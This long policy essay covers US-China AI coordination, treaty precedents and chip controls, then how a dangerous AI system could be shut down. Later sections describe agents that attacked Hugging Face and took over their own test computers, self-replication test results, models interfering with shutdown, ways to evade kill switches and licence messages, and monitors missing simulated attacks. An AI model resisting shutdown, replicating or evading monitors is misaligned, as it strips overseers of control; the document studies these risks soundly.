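Better verification makes a government more confident that its rival will comply, and better evidence of danger lowers the confidence it needs before complying itself. But both governments have to believe the evidence. If one puts the risk at 5 per cent, it will race whatever the other does. The other, knowing this, will race too, even if it puts the risk at 30 per cent. This is a problem for campaigners, who have persuaded many politicians in Europe but not President Trump, who called the warnings a hoax.

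The model's numbers are made up, so 13 per cent is not an estimate of anything about AI. The model also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If one racer brought a 10 per cent risk and two brought 20 per cent, restraint would be the better reply even to a racer. Real governments choose repeatedly, so they can punish cheating by starting to race again, if they discover it before the cheat has a decisive lead. They can also penalise each other. If other countries could impose a penalty of more than 2 on a state that raced alone, restraint would be the better reply to restraint even with no risk of disaster. Finally, the model treats each state as a single player, but companies lobby governments, and a state's next government may disagree with its current one.

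### Why no lead feels large enough

Veldara and Kessin start out even, but the United States is ahead of China. Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. She writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of them had a clear answer. Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, but people still describe China as catching up or about to win. She thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources for useful capabilities.

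The usual ways to widen the lead are tighter export controls and faster American development, which is the race itself. Qian argues convincingly that if no lead is ever enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. Her evidence is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the underlying fear, because a lead of a few months could disappear if only one side slowed down.

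A government that is behind in AI has its own reason to hesitate. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. Beijing would then see a freeze on development as a way to keep China in second place.

The two governments differ more in their public positions than in their conduct. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Supporting the UN commits China to little while no UN body can inspect a data centre or limit a training run, so the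 ministry's position is almost no evidence of whether China would accept inspectors.

The United States and China do share some fears. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has said that their talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In the model, these dangers are part of the shared loss. Agreeing to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists is also much easier than agreeing to limit one's own companies, because neither side gives up any of its lead.

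### What governments have set up so far

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence but may not prescribe policy. The dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, is a meeting where governments and others compare approaches. Neither can make binding rules, inspect developers or punish anyone, and both deal only with non-military AI. They could still affect states' incentives to join and comply with a regulator, because a government is more likely to accept a panel's estimate of the danger if its own experts helped to write it.

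China has founded a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement there. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. That aim includes no power to regulate, and without the United States as a member, the organisation could not regulate American developers even if it had that power.

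The United States has also been gathering partners. In November a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She objected to ideological dividing lines and to closed, exclusive groups, China News Service reported. Each power now has its own group of partner countries, which could make it harder to found a single worldwide body.

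The United States and China have made more progress in their talks than their rhetoric suggests, but not much. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. The former American officials in Chow's report favour the talks partly because the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sound reason to keep talking, but a government can learn about its rival without accepting any limits itself.

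The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed to continue the exchanges and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the next round would take place in November. The White House called the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

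The two sides later fixed 27 November for the meeting, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether they met then. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month, Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who criticised the race to deregulate, wrote an article for Caixin proposing a similar subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries adopted the same tests at home, they would have a common standard without a regulator.

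The incident channel is still mostly a promise. The White House gave no starting date, and nobody has settled which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, the Greek technology site InfoCom reported in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other government. The July attack on Hugging Face shows why such reports matter, since the American government could not have warned anyone until OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The channel would let one government tell the other about a runaway agent, but it has no power to regulate, so each government would decide for itself what to do.

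Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement from the summit included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. In China's official account, which was more general, Xi called on the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

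McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. Past treaties suggest he could be wrong in the longer term, because rivals have accepted much stricter controls on other technologies, though such treaties have also failed badly.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the UN, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the authority was working.

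The Soviet Union instead wanted every state to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

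States could easily quarrel again over the order of steps. A leading state will want working inspections before it gives up an advantage, and the state behind it will suspect that the inspections are meant to keep it behind. MAGIC, the single international laboratory that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed, would make this problem acute because it would have to take over work that American companies lead.

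However, the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons in 1946, and it has no monopoly on advanced AI now. American and Chinese companies both train advanced models, so the two governments could stop the largest training runs on the same day, without either having to go first.

### The atomic agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, but commits them to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the agency check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

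President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only part of the credit, since American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build a bomb. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider powers, but countries can choose whether to accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. When the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty.

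Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an AI treaty could offer access in exchange for restraint. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models might receive cheap and reliable use of existing ones. The nuclear treaty is also encouraging because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of it together during the Cold War, when each had thousands of weapons aimed at the other.

The United States and the Soviet Union used the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit other countries, and it did not stop their own arms race. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for a deal in which the United States and China keep dangerous AI from spreading, but a poor one if the aim is for them to stop building it.

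### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to all 193 members. They must give up chemical weapons, declare their stocks and open relevant factories to inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another member, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in 2023.

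The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that great powers will accept foreign inspectors in private industry, with rules to protect trade secrets. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or manufacturing, and in quantities that fit that purpose. A rule on AI could similarly allow training for approved uses, although a general-purpose model has no single use to approve.

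The Chemical Weapons Convention is weak on enforcement. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later found that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons. Russia repeatedly used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect the Syrian government.

Chemical weapons were also easier to give up than frontier AI would be. By the 1990s the main military powers doubted that the weapons were much use against a prepared enemy, and chemical companies made their money from other products. Frontier models are the main product of some very large companies, and governments expect AI to decide future wars.

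### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has come closest to complete success. Every country has joined, and members have phased out almost 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Its designers addressed the reasons a country might stay out. Members stopped trading in the chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join lost suppliers and customers. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and later a fund to pay their additional costs. A two-thirds majority can also speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without further ratification.

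All of these features would suit an AI agreement. The last is especially useful, because a fixed compute threshold goes out of date.

But the incentives favored restraint much more than in the example of Veldara and Kessin. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States more than it cost, even if no other country cut them, because it would prevent so many skin cancers. Manufacturers could also develop and sell substitutes, whereas nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that would satisfy a government hoping to lead in it.

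Air measurements also revealed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. Distant stations could not detect an illegal AI training run this way, because it releases nothing they could measure.

### Chip restrictions and other penalties

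US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips give some idea of what this kind of pressure can do. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends them to certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. A person familiar with the work of the Chinese developer Moonshot told Reuters that the company might have to wait more than a year between major releases, instead of about six months, if it lost all its computing power abroad, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Its rival Zhipu might not release its next flagship model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

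These are forecasts from unnamed sources. Zhipu had also planned to release its model in November, the month the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly explain the whole delay. Still, controls that slow a leading developer by some months could be very important for enforcing an agreement.

China faces American restrictions whether or not it restrains its AI developers, so they give it no reason to do so. To make the restrictions a penalty for breaking an agreement, Washington would have to relax them when China complied and restore them when it cheated. American officials value the restrictions because they preserve the American lead, and would probably be reluctant to trade them away.

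The pressure may also weaken as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can get under licence, because they are building an alternative that he thinks is many years behind. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs close to the standard of the leading Western developers. If they can, an export ban will put much less pressure on China.

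China can retaliate as well. It processes most of the minerals that chip makers and arms manufacturers need, while the United States dominates chip design. In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers took as retaliation for American chip controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* reports that the ban is suspended until 27 January 2027. Mukherjee writes in *How the US and China are pursuing policies* that each country can do the other enormous economic harm, and that each knows what would follow. He cites the economists Fabio Natalucci and Alessandro Rebucci, who liken the situation to mutually assured destruction. This makes both countries cautious, but neither could punish the other for breaking an AI agreement without serious harm to itself.

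Trade penalties would work much better against smaller countries. A state with no chip industry could not train a frontier model for long if every supplier refused to sell to it. But the suppliers have to agree, and they do not take orders from Washington. Tom Berendsen, foreign minister of the Netherlands, where the chip equipment maker ASML is based, said in Beijing in November that export controls were for the Netherlands to decide. He rejected an American bill that would tighten limits on sales of chip-making equipment to China, according to El Balad.

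Governments could also impose financial sanctions, freezing the assets of a company that broke the rules and cutting its banks off from international payments. Sanctions raise the cost of a programme but often fail to end it. North Korea has faced UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has continued to build weapons. Mukherjee adds that privately issued digital dollars could weaken the banking controls the United States uses to enforce sanctions and limits on chip exports.

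### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that states will protect themselves without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival came close to controlling a superintelligence, or to losing control of one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think that it already describes the position of the leading powers.

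The sabotage could begin with spying and with insiders who quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a state could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Because every state knows this, none should expect to win by racing alone. In the model, the threat removes the gain of 5. Hendrycks and his co-writers want governments to make the threat more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. They also see a role for inspections, which could reassure a nervous rival that it need not strike.

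The obvious objection is that sabotage could escalate into war. The two most likely targets have nuclear weapons, and a government whose largest data centre has just exploded may retaliate before it knows whether the attack is over. A cyberattack on a power supply might also cut power to nearby hospitals.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, which everyone would notice. Deterrence by sabotage lacks this advantage, because the sabotage would have to come before a superintelligence existed, based on an intelligence estimate of how close the rival was. If the estimate overstated the rival's progress, a state would start a conflict over an ordinary model, and if it understated that progress, the state would act too late. The threat could also make everyone less safe by encouraging states to bury data centres or hurry to finish before the other side notices.

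Even successful sabotage may only delay a program. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. An AI developer with a spare copy of its model's weights might recover faster.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could fairly reply that states may resort to sabotage whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it. That risk makes clear warnings between governments worth having. It also supports an agreement, because states have less need to sabotage each other's AI projects if they can inspect them.

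### A bargain between two powers

The United States and China could probably reach a deal faster than 190 governments could write a treaty, but the deal would also affect people in every other country. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, according to VOA. An incident channel between the United States and China would not require either of them to tell Australia about any future breach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would go further and give the two countries a veto over the whole regime, at least at first.

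The leaders who called for an international institution in September wanted every region to have access to trusted evaluation. In a joint statement in November, China and the Netherlands supported a role for the UN in governing military AI. John Gong, an economist in Beijing, said in El Balad's account of the visit that European countries did not want to be left out of the discussions, although they lack the money, skilled staff and energy to build the most advanced systems.

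The complaint is partly about fairness, because two leading powers could write rules that protect their own lead and present them as safety measures. India has long seen the Non-Proliferation Treaty this way, and it refused to join and built a bomb. Excluding other states would also weaken a deal, because the two powers could not enforce it alone. They would need the Netherlands and Taiwan to help control the supply of advanced chips, and other countries could host data centres for anyone who wanted to avoid the rules.

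A two-power agreement could still be the first step. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference and let other countries negotiate changes. Those countries won a firmer promise of access to civilian technology and a commitment to negotiate disarmament, which the superpowers then largely failed to honour.

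## Whether a dangerous AI system can be shut down in practice

Shutting down an AI system is easy while it runs on its developer's own computers, but much harder once there are copies on machines the developer does not control. The journalist Peter Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, who says a cutoff switch for one site is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer calls a worldwide shutdown almost impossible.

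### From a user's account to the internet

Suppose a freight company in Rotterdam uses an AI agent to book cargo space. The agent runs on a model hosted by an American developer, and one night the agent starts breaking into a port's computers. The table lists the points at which someone could intervene, with rough estimates of how long each intervention would take people who have prepared.

| Point of control | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else stops |
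|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Seconds to minutes | The freight company's other work with the model |
| Service interface | The developer and each reseller | Minutes | Every customer's use of the model |
| Running model | Whoever operates the servers | Minutes to days, depending on how many versions are running | The developer's own research and internal use as well |
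| Agent's tools and network access | The freight company, and the owners of the systems that the agent reaches | Seconds for one password, hours to find them all | Other programs that use the same passwords or connections |
| Data centre's power | The data centre's operator or the electricity company | Minutes | Everything else in the building |
| Chips | Nobody yet; a regulator, under some proposals | Up to the length of a licence | All other work on the same chips |
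| Wider internet | Thousands of separate network operators | Hours to days, and never completely | Payments, hospitals, communications and much else |

Closing the freight company's account is quick and does little damage, but it may not stop the agent. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and memory and connects it to other software. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if it loses the first. If the American developer cut off the agent, the harness might send the same task to a Chinese model. The new model might refuse the task or do it badly, but the freight company would still need to shut down the harness to be sure the agent had stopped. A tendency to cheat that a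 model acquires in training can appear in any harness, so Nguyen's argument that a model without a harness cannot be rogue is doubtful.

An agent also needs passwords and connections to do any damage. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets a customer halt a single request, session or agent, or everything on the company's account, and then blocks the passwords the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But such a tool can block only the passwords it manages. If the agent had stolen others from the port, the port would have to change them itself.

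Stopping the model takes longer when a developer is running many versions of it, which is partly why OpenAI needed nine days in July 2026. The computers that receive the stop command may also be unreliable. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that in the July attack the agents took over the group of computers running their own test. An engineer who sends a stop command to such computers has to trust software that the agents may have altered. Cutting the power avoids this problem, but staff must also disconnect the batteries and generators, and every other customer in the building loses service.

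### Chip licences that expire

A chip could be designed to stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue. Girish Sastry and colleagues discussed this in their 2024 paper on regulating computing hardware. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a design in which a small extra processor attached to the AI chip would hold a digital certificate. A regulator would renew the certificate from time to time, and the chip would stop if the regulator revoked it or let it lapse. The chip might also disable itself if someone tried to modify it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, also proposed a similar "operating license" in 2024.

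The owner of a chip, or the AI system running on it, might block an off command by cutting the chip's connection. This would not work against an expiring licence, because a chip that cannot receive a new licence stops when the old one runs out.

The regulator would have to choose how long each chip's licence lasts. With a 30-day licence, a chip would run for 15 more days on average after the regulator decided not to renew the licence. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a renewal message every minute, so that a chip would stop almost as soon as the regulator stopped sending them. But a two-minute failure of the regulator's computers would then stop every chip in the scheme, including those running a hospital's software. Chips with longer licences that the regulator could cancel by message would keep running through such a failure, but someone could block the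 cancellation message.

The simplest kind of licence covers a chip, whatever model is running on it. To stop a dangerous model, the regulator would need to know which chips were running it. Otherwise it would have to stop a whole data centre, or many. It would also have to guard the secret key it used to sign licences, because a thief with the key could keep a dangerous system running after the regulator had tried to stop it.

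The hardware needed for chip licences is not ready. Versions exist, but engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated attempts to get round them, according to the Center for a New American Security, cited by Axios. A state that had the chips in its own buildings would have plenty of time to try. The Indian Express (2026) reports that changing chip designs in this way could take years, because designers would have to avoid making the chips slower. A new design would also not affect the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips already in use, many of which will work for years. Chip licences might therefore help to control future systems, but they can't be used to shut down current ones in an emergency.

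### Who has the weights

When only the developer hosts a model, every copy runs on computers the developer owns or rents, so the developer can withdraw the model from every customer at short notice, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The American bill is aimed at this case.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* reports that a House of Lords committee asked Microsoft and Meta executives in late 2023 whether a company could recall an unsafe model, and that the executives avoided the question. Governments could still order cloud companies to stop running the model, which would keep it from most people who have no suitable chips of their own.

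The British AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If a developer shut down a closed model because it was dangerously good at hacking, a comparable open model that nobody could withdraw might be available about half a year later. Companies and governments could use that time to repair their software, but they could not count on the shutdown to protect them for longer.

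A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can also run it beyond the developer's reach. If a criminal gang runs the model on rented chips, the cloud company can cut the gang off once someone traces it. A government that steals the weights can run the model in its own data centres and ignore foreign orders. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. A government that had stolen a model would still have a reason to shut it down if it escaped control, because the government's own computers would be among the first at risk.

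The hardest system to stop is one that has copied itself onto other people's machines, because no one has a list of those machines. Suppose copies are running on 100 independent hosts, each a computer or group of computers with a different owner, and the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of stopping any one copy. Their chance of stopping every copy is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 hosts, it would be about 0.004 per cent.

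If a second search were as effective as the first, the two together would stop each copy with a probability of 99.99 per cent, and all 100 with a probability of 99 per cent. But the copies that survived the first search would probably be the hardest to find, and they might have made new copies in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that the hosts are independent. If all 100 hosts belonged to customers of one cloud company, the company might be able to stop the copies together.

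The size of the largest models limits where they can spread. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a copy would need at least 13 chips. Few people own that many, and those who do may notice that someone else is using them. Smaller models can run on far more machines.

### How likely a system is to spread

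Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says no technical measure can currently guarantee that a kill switch would work, according to HeadTopics. He especially doubts that one could stop a model that copies itself across household devices, since cutting off data centres would not stop it. The largest models would not fit on such devices, but a small model might, and a harness on a laptop could send requests to a larger model elsewhere.

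Andrew Strait, a former head of societal resilience at the AI Security Institute, has an objection that applies even if no system ever copies itself. He says kill switches assume a clear process for stopping something, whereas the danger may come from many agents and people reacting to one another very quickly. For example, a supermarket's ordering agent and a supplier's pricing agent, each running on a different company's model, might push each other into ever larger orders. Neither agent would be rogue, and stopping only one might leave the other buying or selling on false assumptions. The supermarket and the supplier would have to agree beforehand on how to halt both.

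Hobbhahn's scenario requires a model that can spread. *RepliBench*, a set of tests published by the AI Security Institute in 2025, divides this ability into 86 smaller tasks. A model would have to obtain money or computing power, copy its weights out of the developer's computers, set itself up on new machines and stay there. The five frontier models tested succeeded at many of the tasks but struggled to pass customer identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. The institute treats failure on these tasks as evidence that a model cannot replicate on its own, but a model that passed them all might still be unable to.

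By December 2025 the UK's AISI was reporting that AI models had success rates above 60 per cent on its self-replication tests, up from under 5 per cent two years earlier. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

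*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) then tested the whole process on a network of deliberately vulnerable computers. Agents broke into a machine, installed a copy of a model and started it, and a successful copy could repeat the process on another machine. When the task was to copy the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and those running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent.

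These figures overstate the danger in two ways. The researchers told the agents to replicate, gave them targets with suitable chips and used no system to detect intruders, as the website Live in the Future points out. Qwen's weights are also public, so the frontier models did not have to copy their own weights out of a guarded laboratory. But an escaped open-weight model could do harm too, and AI models have become better at breaking into computers since the tests. In a test published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise in 5 hours and 18 minutes for $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute had expected the exercise to last for months. The version it tested lacked the public version's safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now considers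 assessments of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

The institute's 2025 reassurance is therefore weaker now, at least for the part of replication that depends on hacking. The July attack also showed that agents will break into other companies' servers without being told to. But the hacking exercise did not test running a frontier model on a server and keeping it hidden, which is still much harder than running some code there.

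### Last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival. The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion could destroy electronics on the ground by inducing high voltages in their wiring. At its strongest, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna.

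However, a windowless building with metal siding reduces the strength of the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer expects large data centres to be relatively well shielded. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. They would probably damage power grids badly, leaving people less able to fight the AI if it survived. Other nuclear powers would have no way to tell the explosions from the start of a war.

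Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but might not work either. The largest networks announce which addresses they can reach. If they all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of the companies running them are outside the United States. The government might have more success with the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website and other names into numeric addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are American. But other computers keep copies of the information, so most look-ups would fail only after about a day, and an AI system could use the numeric addresses directly.

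Cutting the physical connections would take even more cooperation. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchanges, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some of it.

Nguyen says that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch works. On Vermeer's analysis, even that would not be enough. A shutdown might stop a system from spreading or coordinating its copies, but it would leave the existing copies running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

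Vermeer also discusses using other AI against the rogue system. One kind of program would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needed. Another, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would find and delete copies of the rogue system. He thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work, partly because the hunters could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. But nobody has built them for this purpose, and a hunter independent enough to defeat the rogue system might itself be hard to control.

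He concludes that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. With agreed procedures, they could carry out many local shutdowns at once instead of attempting a global one. Britain has begun to plan for smaller emergencies. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including ways to contain them, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

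### Knowing that a shutdown is needed

A kill switch is useful only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended. The company now uses an AI monitor that reads the reasoning agents write as they work and alerts staff if an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

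The new rule is a real trigger because the activity stops if staff are unsure. But it might not prevent a confident mistake like the one in June, since people following it could have called that alert a false alarm. The monitor also depends on agents writing down what they are really doing.

Monitoring can miss many attacks, as Anthropic found when it ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each for a risk report on Opus 4.6. The monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. Researchers designed the attacks for the test, so the results do not measure how often the monitoring catches ordinary misbehaviour, and Anthropic has since had months to improve the monitoring. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

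Making a monitor more sensitive also produces more false alarms. If a company checked 10 million agent sessions a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, its staff would have to deal with 1,000 false alarms every day. At 30 minutes each, this would take 500 hours, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic, which would save time but leave nobody to recognise a false alarm before the system stops.

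A government may not know that a dangerous system exists. The AI Security Institute (2026) warned Andy Burnham in a letter of 29 November that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them. ControlAI says that if another developer noticed a problem, reaching the right people and persuading them to act could take hours, days or longer.

Officials may know that an attack is under way without knowing which system to shut down. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about rogue AI agents, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned only about a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Until then, they could not have known there was an AI system to shut down. RAND found that identifying the source of the attack was essential for deciding how to respond.

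### Whether a system would allow it

An AI system might resist shutdown without any instinct for survival, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In the paper's model, the machine can act without letting a human intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

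Suppose a machine is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to a human, and the machine does not know which. Acting yields −5 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the machine defers to a human who knows the true value, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the machine off when it is worth −20, which yields +5 on average. The machine does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the human's decision prevents a mistake that the machine could not have recognised.

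This advantage disappears if the machine is certain of its own judgement. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both yield +10, so it gains nothing by deferring. This certainty is dangerous only when the machine is wrong, because a machine that was always right would not need an off switch.

Human mistakes make deferring less attractive. If the human makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, deferring in the original example yields 3.5 instead of 5, though it is still the best choice. But a machine that put the chance of a good outcome above about 95 per cent would now expect a better result from acting without permission. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

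The model assumes that the machine is trying to do what is good for the human. Developers can't yet reliably give an AI system that aim, or the right amount of doubt about how to achieve it. An agent whose only goal was to pass a test would gain nothing from a human's judgement about whether it should cheat. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that, in some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut down or delete an AI system. Shutdown should therefore not depend on the system's cooperation. The people in charge need controls that the system cannot reach, such as a separate network for stop commands and a way to cut the power by hand.

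### The case for an imperfect switch

A kill switch could be useful even if it could not stop a system that had already spread around the world. In the most common case so far, the model is running on computers that its developer controls. Vermeer, whose study is pessimistic about global measures, told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026. Shutting down a model while it is still in one place also prevents it from making copies that would be hard to find later.

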